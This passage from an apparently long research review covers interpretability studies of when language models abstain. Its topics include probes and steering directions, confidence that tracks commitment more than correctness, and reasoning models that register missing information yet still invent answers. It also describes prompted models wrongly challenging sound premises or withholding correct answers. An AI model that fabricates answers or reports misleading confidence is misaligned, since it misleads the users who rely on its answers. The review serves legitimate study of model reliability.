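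The direction did better than the logistic probe on new datasets. When the researchers moved each detector to a new dataset, the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the probe and 7.4% for the direction. Most of the direction's remaining loss came from the threshold. Once the researchers reset it for each new dataset, F1 was only 2.6% lower than for directions derived from that dataset. As with the conjectures, the ranking was more reliable than the scores themselves. A detector with a fixed threshold could therefore flag too much or too little when users start asking a different type of question.

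The direction also transferred, though less well, to questions that come without a passage. With a reset threshold, F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware, which includes philosophical and subjective questions, and 59% to 62% on CREPE, which contains internet users' questions, many of which rest on a false assumption. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the method's errors on two of the passage datasets and judged that the benchmark's label was wrong in 26 of them, so the method may be somewhat better than its scores indicate.

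### Answer confidence and answerability

A model can get an answerable question wrong, or it can answer a question that has no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal can warn of both errors. Five open-weight models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 300 SelfAware questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner sorted the questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

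The experiment compared output confidence with the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Output confidence combined the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens. Wagner trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each, so that the activations wouldn't have an advantage merely from having a trained classifier.

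| Source of the score | What the score has to separate | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Right answers from wrong ones | 0.64–0.84 |
| Output confidence | Answerable questions from unanswerable ones | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | Right answers from wrong ones | 0.59–0.88 |
| Activations | Answerable questions from unanswerable ones | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question could be answered. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Any threshold strict enough to block most of the unanswerable questions would also block a large share of the right answers. The probe's average scores were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions, so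 it separated unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The training labels might have forced that result, because they put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore trained another probe only on right answers and unanswerable questions. It still grouped the wrong answers with the right ones, and separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

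A system can combine the two signals by answering only when both are above their thresholds. Wagner allowed a system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. Within these limits, a two-threshold system built on Llama 3.1 8B let through 12 of the model's 16 correct answers in the final test, compared with 5 for a system that used output confidence alone. The counts are small, and a classifier trained to combine both signals into a single score let through 13.

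Differences in wording explain at least part of the probe's near-perfect score. The answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware come from different sources and use different words. Wagner trained a classifier on only the word counts of each question, with no access to any model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87, which means that much of what the probe detected was already in the wording.

Some of the signal goes beyond wording. The SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.76 on matched questions about real and invented countries, which share no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Output confidence scored higher than either, with 0.90 on the country questions, apparently because names the model had never seen lowered its confidence. Confidence can therefore reveal that a question has no answer when something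 in the question lowers it, but it fails when the model produces a fluent answer anyway.

### Questions with a false premise

CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from the same internet forum. About a quarter rest on a false premise. Wagner took 500 of the false-premise questions and 500 ordinary ones, and word counts now scored only 0.59 at telling them apart. Output confidence was close to guessing, at 0.49 to 0.58. Logistic probes scored 0.69 to 0.73, and directions like those of Lavi and colleagues scored 0.74 to 0.78.

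The logistic probe outperformed the word counts by about the same margin on both benchmarks, 0.10 to 0.12 on SelfAware and 0.10 to 0.14 on CREPE. The margins aren't strictly comparable, because AUROC can't exceed 1.0 and the word counts already scored high on SelfAware. They still suggest that the activations added a moderate amount of information on both benchmarks, and that the probe scored 0.99 on SelfAware but 0.73 on CREPE mostly because SelfAware questions are easier to classify from their wording alone.

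Wagner found that asking models directly whether a question's premise was sound did not help much. The answers had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 in four models and 0.43, worse than guessing, in the fifth. Qwen2.5 7B rated nearly all the questions as sound, with an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise.

Developers often respond to this kind of failure by adding an instruction. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, the model explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions, and in doing so denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made the models much more likely to object but no better at telling when they should.

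Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions would get the instruction. When only the 35% or so that the probe rated most suspicious got it, Llama challenged 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The published rates imply that the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, a smaller gain than the tripling of precision that Wagner describes. Those figures also depend on the test's even split between sound and false-premise questions. If a quarter of questions had a false premise, as in CREPE as a whole, only half of the challenges would be justified (0.25 × 42% and 0.75 × 14% are both 10.5%).

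Llama could be right to challenge a premise and still correct it wrongly. When every question included the instruction, automatic checking against CREPE's corrections confirmed that Llama had correctly challenged 47% of the false premises. In the version with the probe, the gate was in Wagner's software. Llama's activations already contained the information, but the model didn't use it to choose which premises to challenge.

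### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Stated confidence is often the only signal available to users, who may naturally read it as the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this reading in eight models. Each model first answered a question and then stated its confidence in a separate step, with no mention yet of abstaining. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

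Kumaran calculated how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether its answer was right, and how well it predicted whether the model would commit to that answer. Stated confidence predicted the decision better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the four models that answered without writing out any reasoning, log-probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and predicted the decision about equally well. Every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, so the decisions were not arbitrary.

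The higher figure for the decision may not mean much on its own. If a model answers whenever its rough estimate of being right exceeds 70%, that estimate will predict the decision perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to an answer.

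That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the model's decision nor its correctness. This is true if the noise arises when the model reports its estimate. But if the estimate itself is noisy and the model acts on it, the noise also affects the decision, so the remainder will predict the decision without predicting correctness. The results therefore also fit a model that makes a noisy estimate of correctness and acts on it.

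Either explanation makes stated confidence less useful as a warning. A model's stated confidence could reflect only its readiness to commit to an answer, and that readiness could be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Such a model would abstain whenever its confidence was low, so it would appear to screen its answers well, but it would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate. Researchers who show that a model acts on its stated confidence therefore also need to show that the confidence tracks correctness. Users can be misled too, because a model that has decided to give an answer will tend to report high confidence in it even when it is wrong.

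Log-probabilities are not always better than stated confidence. In models that reason at length before answering, the final token often has a probability near 100% because the model has already settled on an answer while reasoning. In the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two signals in such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better in four.

Kumaran found the same imbalance in activations. Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before the option to abstain appeared, a probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. A probe trained on a model's own abstentions may therefore be an excellent predictor of whether the model will abstain but a weak predictor of whether it should.

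### What a high probe score establishes

Even on new examples, a high score doesn't show that the probe has found the property the researcher had in mind, or that the model uses it. The probe may simply have memorised its training labels. A single layer of a small model may contain 2,048 numbers, and with only 300 examples a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on new examples exposes this unless they share names or phrases with the old ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, this probe can succeed only by memorising them.

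A researcher could apply the same idea to questions about countries by giving each country a random label, training the control probe on some questions about each one, and testing it on others. If the real probe is 95% accurate and the control probe is 90% accurate, the real result is unimpressive, because such a probe can do nearly as well by learning country names. The result is much stronger if the control probe stays near 50%.

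In SelfAware, a question's wording is related to whether it can be answered, so a control task wouldn't have exposed the problem. To detect it, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, like Wagner's word counts, or use questions with fixed wording. Wagner also tried fixed wording, asking about capitals, languages and currencies and changing only the country. Readouts from activations detected the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output confidence. These tests covered only two small models and at most 59 groups of questions, but they are better evidence of an internal signal than the 0.99 on SelfAware.

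Even a probe that passes such controls may not predict what matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step, such as a result that was off by one or in the wrong unit. In all five setups, a probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The score hardly changed when they kept every version of a test problem out of the probe's training data, and it stayed above 0.91 on types of error absent from that data.

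The same probe was no better than chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. That figure is less certain because the models got at most 31% of the clean problems right, which left few correct answers for an error to spoil. It still shows why the label matters. The probe had learned to detect a planted error, so an alarm built on it would go off just as readily when the model was about to recover as when it was about to fail.

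Goel and colleagues also had models redo the step before the one the probe flagged, replacing the planted error with a fresh result. This reduced the share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%. The models' accuracy did not improve correspondingly, which suggests that the state the probe detected was not causing the wrong answers.

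## Whether the internal signal causes the decision to abstain

Some internal signals affect what a model does. The best evidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who raised and lowered a confidence-related signal inside Gemma 3 27B and moved its abstention rate between 7% and 67%. The other three phases of their four-phase experiment, for which they mainly report results from GPT-4o, examined when a model abstains and whether instructions can change its threshold for abstaining.

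### From confidence to abstention

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 four-option questions without abstaining, and it got 63.7% right. Its raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided its logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) by 4.1, a value fitted on 1,000 other questions. With only two options, this would turn a 99% probability into 75%. The adjusted confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

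The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt included the warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct option. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

Confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions. The option to abstain can't have influenced that confidence, because it wasn't available yet. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstention became less likely only gradually as confidence rose, and by the fitted curve, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence.

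GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. If abstaining scores zero, this change raises the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times the credit for a right one.

Something other than confidence might have driven the abstentions, so Kumaran and colleagues also measured the effects of each question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and a numerical summary of its meaning. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any of these. But the summary kept only 23% of the variation between questions, so it could have missed a cue such as an unfamiliar name. Ruling out such a cue required changing the confidence signal itself.

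### Changing the signal

For the third phase, the researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the prompt as a steering vector. On 500 new questions, they added this vector to Gemma's activations or subtracted it, scaled to at most 6% of the activations' usual size. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

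The effect is large and in the direction expected if confidence gates abstention, but it is less clear that the vector represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. These probabilities averaged 64% and 12% in the high group, and 29% and 27% in the low group. The vector therefore also reflects how likely Gemma was to pick the abstain option, and adding that would change abstention whatever role confidence played. The researchers chose this method because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from. A cleaner test would take the vector from the first phase, which had no abstain option, and apply it in the second.

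They also estimated how much of the effect went through confidence and how much through a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence. Their analysis attributes 67% to confidence and 26% to policy. But it measures the change in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. Gemma picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the abstain option is more probable than the best answer. This measure of confidence is therefore very close to the decision it is supposed to explain, and would probably account for much of the effect of any vector that changed abstention.

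The percentages are also less precise than they look. Because the statistical model is non-linear, the three effects (through confidence, through policy, and the remaining direct effect) add up to more than the total effect. If each is divided by the sum of the three instead, confidence accounts for about half, policy for a fifth and the direct effect for the rest.

Steering changed how often Gemma abstained much more than how well it selected which answers to withhold. Accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% under the strongest push toward low confidence and 53.7% under the strongest push toward high confidence, which implies that about half of the extra answers Gemma withheld were right. This is consistent with the AUROC of only 0.62 for using Gemma's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's abstention appears to respond to its internal confidence, which is a poor measure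 of its competence.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain if the estimate was below a threshold of *T*%, which ranged from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as *T* rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. But it did not apply the threshold literally. At 80% confidence, a model following the instruction would abstain only when *T* was above 80, but GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when *T* was about 46.

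With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until *T* reached 80, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the second-phase questions, too few to analyse well. The four remaining models all abstain fairly readily, but a model that almost never abstains, even under a prompt this cautious, is the most likely to lack a gate.

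### The parts of a model that push toward answering

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains, using ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

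They made a list of tokens that begin replies such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin, measured just before the model writes anything:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A margin of zero or more means the model leans toward answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 and answered. In 97.6% of cases across all the models, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

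The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive on 27% of unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The margin can be split among a model's components because each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The components in each layer are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes the information at each token. If the last rescaling step is held fixed, the margin is a constant plus one contribution from each component. Suppose the constant is 0.5, two early components contribute 3 and 2, and two late ones contribute −1 and −1.5. The margin is then 3, and the model answers. For the model to abstain, the two late contributions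 would have had to total less than −5.5.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Through about the first 80% of a model's depth, the running total of contributions rose in favour of answering, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. It then fell sharply on questions the model correctly declined. They conclude that components promoting abstention act late and are often too weak to reverse the earlier build-up.

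To find these components, they gave each one a multiplier between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained the multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training with added pressure to turn every component off, and again with pressure to turn every component on. If a component stayed on despite the pressure to turn off, they called it commitment-promoting. If it stayed off despite the pressure to turn on, they called it abstention-promoting. The two groups together, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up 5.2% of components in the median model.

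The label "abstention-promoting" is misleading. Training tends to turn off a component that pushes toward answering more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so these components make the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, 17.1% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way, but AUROC fell by only 0.03. These components seem to push toward abstaining in general and carry little information about when abstaining is appropriate.

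The "commitment-promoting" components matter more for telling the questions apart. Removing them lowered AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. It also made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 3.4% changing the other way. Damage to the models may explain part of this, because any token outside the abstaining list counts as an answer, even nonsense.

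Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold had much the same effect as a stricter threshold. False commitments fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, while false abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the components a thousandfold still left some false commitments. At that strength, rescaling inside the model cancels the extra size and leaves only the components' direction, so further amplification would make little difference.

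These components were more useful to an outside classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the components' contributions and decide whether the model should answer. Decision accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and false abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same network gave almost no improvement when it read randomly chosen components. A simple logistic classifier achieved most of the improvement, so the network's complexity mattered less than the choice of components.

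Most of the benefit came from answering more of the answerable questions. The published accuracies imply that false commitments fell from 29.6% to about 24.5%, a modest reduction for a paper about why models "hallucinate instead of abstaining". As in Wagner's experiment, the better gate is in software outside the model.

### The angle between detecting and refusing

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real equivalents. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. The invented names probably made detection easier, but a single attention head also separated well-known real entities from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

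The researchers compared a direction that detects fakes with one that produces refusals. They took both from the model's output weights, which contain a row of numbers for each token. Activations that point along a token's row raise that token's logit. For the refusal direction, they averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", then subtracted the average of the rows for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". For the detection direction, they contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris".

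The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an angle of about 83° between them (a cosine of 0.12). In three other models the cosine was between 0.13 and 0.20. Galeone and colleagues think this small but consistent overlap reflects how language models are built.

A simpler explanation is that the two lists of tokens overlap. "I" is on the cautious side of both and "The" is on the confident side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the rows were otherwise unrelated and equally long, this overlap would give a cosine of 0.05/√(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.11. A detecting direction taken from activations instead of chosen tokens had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusing direction, close to what chance would produce.

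The two detecting directions also affected behaviour differently. Adding the one from activations made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. Adding the one from the output weights for words that begin cautious replies cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, with no refusals on 50 questions about real things. Detection therefore gave some control over behaviour, but only with the direction from output weights.

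Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detecting direction 15° toward the refusing one and steered the model with the result. In a test on harder questions, this raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously fake names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It made the model wrongly refuse only one of 55 questions about real things. It's unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the test compared it only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 fakes, the model refused 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, 90% with the 15° rotation and 80% with a direction perpendicular to the detecting one. The steered results differ by only one or two questions.

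The paper warns against using the angle to predict whether steering will work. Gemma wraps its JSON output in code formatting. Adding one direction from the output weights stops this completely, even though that direction is almost perpendicular to a formatting detector built from activations. The two detectors of fake entities are also about 83° apart, although both separate the groups almost perfectly. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about a fake entity without any steering.

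Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the direction that best detects a difference needn't be the direction in which someone wants to change the activations. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first differs by 2 on average between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the second differs by 1. Within each group, the first has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. The direction from one average to the other is (2, 1). The best linear detector divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives (0.5, 4) because the second number is much more reliable. The two directions are 56° apart even though they come from the same data.

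Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering with them changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between averages. For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the difference between averages. Researchers therefore have to measure how much control they lose by steering with a detector, because the loss depends on the property.

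### Features for known and unknown names

Earlier research on the same small Gemma model found a feature with much stronger control over refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. They looked for features that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and another on "Michael Jordan". The same two features also separated known from unknown names across athletes, films, cities and songs.

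Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These pushes were about twice the size of the model's activations. Relative to activation size, they were more than 30 times the largest push Kumaran and colleagues used. A push that large shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not that it normally does. A second test is more informative about ordinary behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could produce output in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply.

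Galeone and colleagues, by contrast, amplified a different feature for unrecognised names by a factor of up to 50 in Gemma 2 2B and saw no change in refusals. Their feature was in layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found the most general features in the middle layers. The location may matter because the unknown-name feature seems to work by disrupting the attention heads that later collect facts about the name. A feature in layer 22 may appear too late to affect them.

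*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In this account, the model declines by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. If a familiar name suppresses the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact, it can invent an answer. The refusal thus depends on whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer.

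The researchers traced such mechanisms in an approximate copy of the model built from 30 million features, then tested them by changing features in the real model. They say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The known-entity finding is therefore good evidence that a commercial model can contain such a gate, but it doesn't establish how often the model relies on it.

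### Steering that fails to correct answers

Several results from 2026 seem to contradict all this. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then added the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

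It is a little suspicious that the push corrected no wrong answers at all, since a push that changes many answers should correct a few by chance. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, even a push in a random direction corrected 6% to 9% of errors on questions the model sometimes answered correctly. The lack of corrections may therefore mean that Roy and colleagues' push changed very few answers. They applied it at only one layer and one position, and acknowledge that they may have configured it badly.

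*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence because the steering clearly had an effect. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Steering changed 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail. But none of the 29 ways of steering reliably improved accuracy, and one lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. As a check on the method, Liu successfully steered the same model toward refusing requests.

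The signal in Liu's experiment was fairly weak. A probe recognised this type of failure among wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing the more common type would have scored 66.7%. The paper's abstract reports the 71.6% as "balanced accuracy", which gives both types equal weight, but the main text gives the balanced accuracy as 62.3%.

Neither experiment tested whether the signal could make a model abstain. Correcting an answer requires information that differs from question to question, since the right option may be B on one and D on the next. A single fixed direction for "this answer is probably wrong" doesn't contain that information. Abstaining is the same response to every question, so the same direction could in principle be enough to cause it.

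The signals did help when researchers used them to choose or withhold answers. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a completed answer was right, and its AUROC on new questions was 0.610. Keeping only the 60% of answers that it rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Choosing the highest-rated of ten answers to each question raised accuracy by 5.3 points, but taking the most common answer raised it by 7.4. Goel and colleagues used their probe for planted errors to choose between several versions of the next step. In Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to establish a rate.

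### Why the results differ

Sadeghi and Becker also tested abstention directly, using 4,000 trivia questions and allowing the models to say "I don't know". For each question, they took the model's answer and five more random samples, then separated the questions where none of the six was right ("unknown") from those where at least one was. They then shifted the model's activations toward "unknown", along the difference between the two groups' average activations.

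The effect of steering on abstention depended on how consistently the model gave the same wrong answer. An error counted as uncertain if the original wrong answer appeared in at most two of the five samples, and as confident if it appeared in at least four. Steering increased abstention on uncertain errors by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, but on confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Abstention on questions the models had answered correctly rose by 7, 3 and 1 points.

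Steering along the detector's direction worked about as well in two of the models, and in the third it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points instead of 44. Steering along a probe's direction can therefore change whether a model abstains, even though it fails to fix wrong answers.

| Experiment | What the direction separates | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | High and low preference for answering over abstaining | Choosing the abstain option | Abstention moved between 7.0% and 66.5% |
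| Ferrando and colleagues | Known and unknown names | Declining | Almost 100% refusal in Gemma 2 2B, less in larger models |
| Galeone and colleagues, direction from activations | Fake and real entities | Declining | Fewer refusals |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Questions with and without a right answer in six tries | Saying "I don't know" | 18 to 44 points more abstention on uncertain errors, 2 to 5 on confident ones |
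| Roy and colleagues | Wrong and right answers | Giving the right answer | None corrected |
| Liu | Failed and correct reasoning | Giving the right answer | No reliable improvement |

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as success. Steering usually changed how often the model abstained when it had that option, but failed when the model had to produce the right answer. The exception to the first result is the direction that Galeone and colleagues took from activations. They suggest that it picked up differences in prompt wording, which would explain why it didn't produce refusals.

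The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers build the direction. Kumaran and colleagues included the probability of abstaining in theirs. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the models already declined most questions, so abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the examples with no right answer. Their direction therefore largely separates questions a model was going to decline from those it would answer correctly. Both experiments are strong evidence that a model's inclination to abstain affects whether it abstains, but weaker evidence that a separate assessment of its own competence does.

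Model size alone can't explain the pattern. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in the larger models they tested, and Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B resisted the steering that had worked on the 2B version. Yet Kumaran and colleagues changed the abstention rate by almost 60 points in a 27-billion-parameter model with a comparatively small push. These models also differ in training, and the experiments used different prompts and layers, so nobody can yet isolate the effect of size.

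Confident errors are the hardest for this kind of gate to stop. A model that gives the same wrong answer almost every time has little internal sign of doubt, and pushing it toward "unknown" hardly helped. A random push also increased abstention on uncertain errors more than on confident ones, though the effect was much smaller than with the direction for "unknown". Part of the apparent control over abstention may therefore come from answers already close to changing.

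## Models that recognise an unanswerable question and answer it

Many language models correctly judge a question unanswerable when asked whether it can be answered, yet answer it when asked the question directly. Asking for the judgement first often closes this gap. To show that the gap exists, researchers must measure recognition separately from the answer, but some of the best-known results are based only on the answer.

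### Reasoning training and abstention

In the broadest survey of how often models answer when they shouldn't, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Abstention was close to 100% on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, with average abstention nearly the same in Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

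Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in maths and science, where the extra training had made the models more accurate. Letting one reasoning model reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for definite answers.

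None of this shows that the models had recognised the problem, because a model that notices nothing will also answer. The best evidence of recognition in the benchmark is the models' written reasoning, which expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. But that doubt is a weak scope signal, because when Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstention, more of the abstentions fell on answerable questions. This was particularly clear in s1, a model whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

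Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have the same weakness. The models compared in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) solved most well-specified questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information.

Gu and colleagues also measured recognition within each response by having a second language model check whether the reasoning identified missing information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, identified missing information on 45.3% of the questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Each model therefore abstained on only about 40% of the questions where it had identified missing information.

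This is good evidence of a gap, since both measurements come from the same response. But the gap accounts for less than half of the failures. The DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 81.4% of the questions, and on 54.7% its reasoning never identified any missing information. In about two-thirds of its failures, then, the model showed no sign of having recognised the problem.

### Interrupting a model partway through

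*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* makes the stronger claim that reasoning models recognise a problem is faulty but fail to act on it. The researchers gave altered competition problems to five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models gave that reply on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

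The researchers tested whether the models had recognised the flaw by interrupting the reasoning in failed attempts at many points and making the model answer at once. More than half of the attempts that had never reached a conclusion produced "I don't know" at an interruption, as did some of those that had ended in a made-up answer. The researchers also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right.

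Both measures probably overstate recognition. Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, and "I don't know" halfway through a problem may only mean that the model hasn't solved it yet. Probes on the models' activations avoid the leading question, and by the end of the reasoning most probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy. By then, though, a model may have written that a value is missing, and the probe could be detecting that text.

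The title also describes only some of the failures. R1-Distill-Llama-8B made up an answer to 27.8% of the unanswerable problems, but on 55.3% it kept reworking the problem until it ran out of tokens, without reaching any conclusion. The proportions were similar in the two other models with a published breakdown, so only about a third of the failures were wrong answers.

The researchers then tried to make the models act on the signal. Their software ran a probe after each segment of reasoning. When the probe's score for unanswerability passed a threshold, the software inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if any step depended on that information. The software could also end the reasoning early. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three percentage points in every model.

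The warning increased abstention more than the early stop did. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the full method raised abstention from 16.9% to 60.9%. The warning alone raised it to 43.3%, and the early stop alone to 26.1%. The early stop alone also increased made-up answers, from 27.8% to 33.4%.

### Ambiguity and clarifying questions

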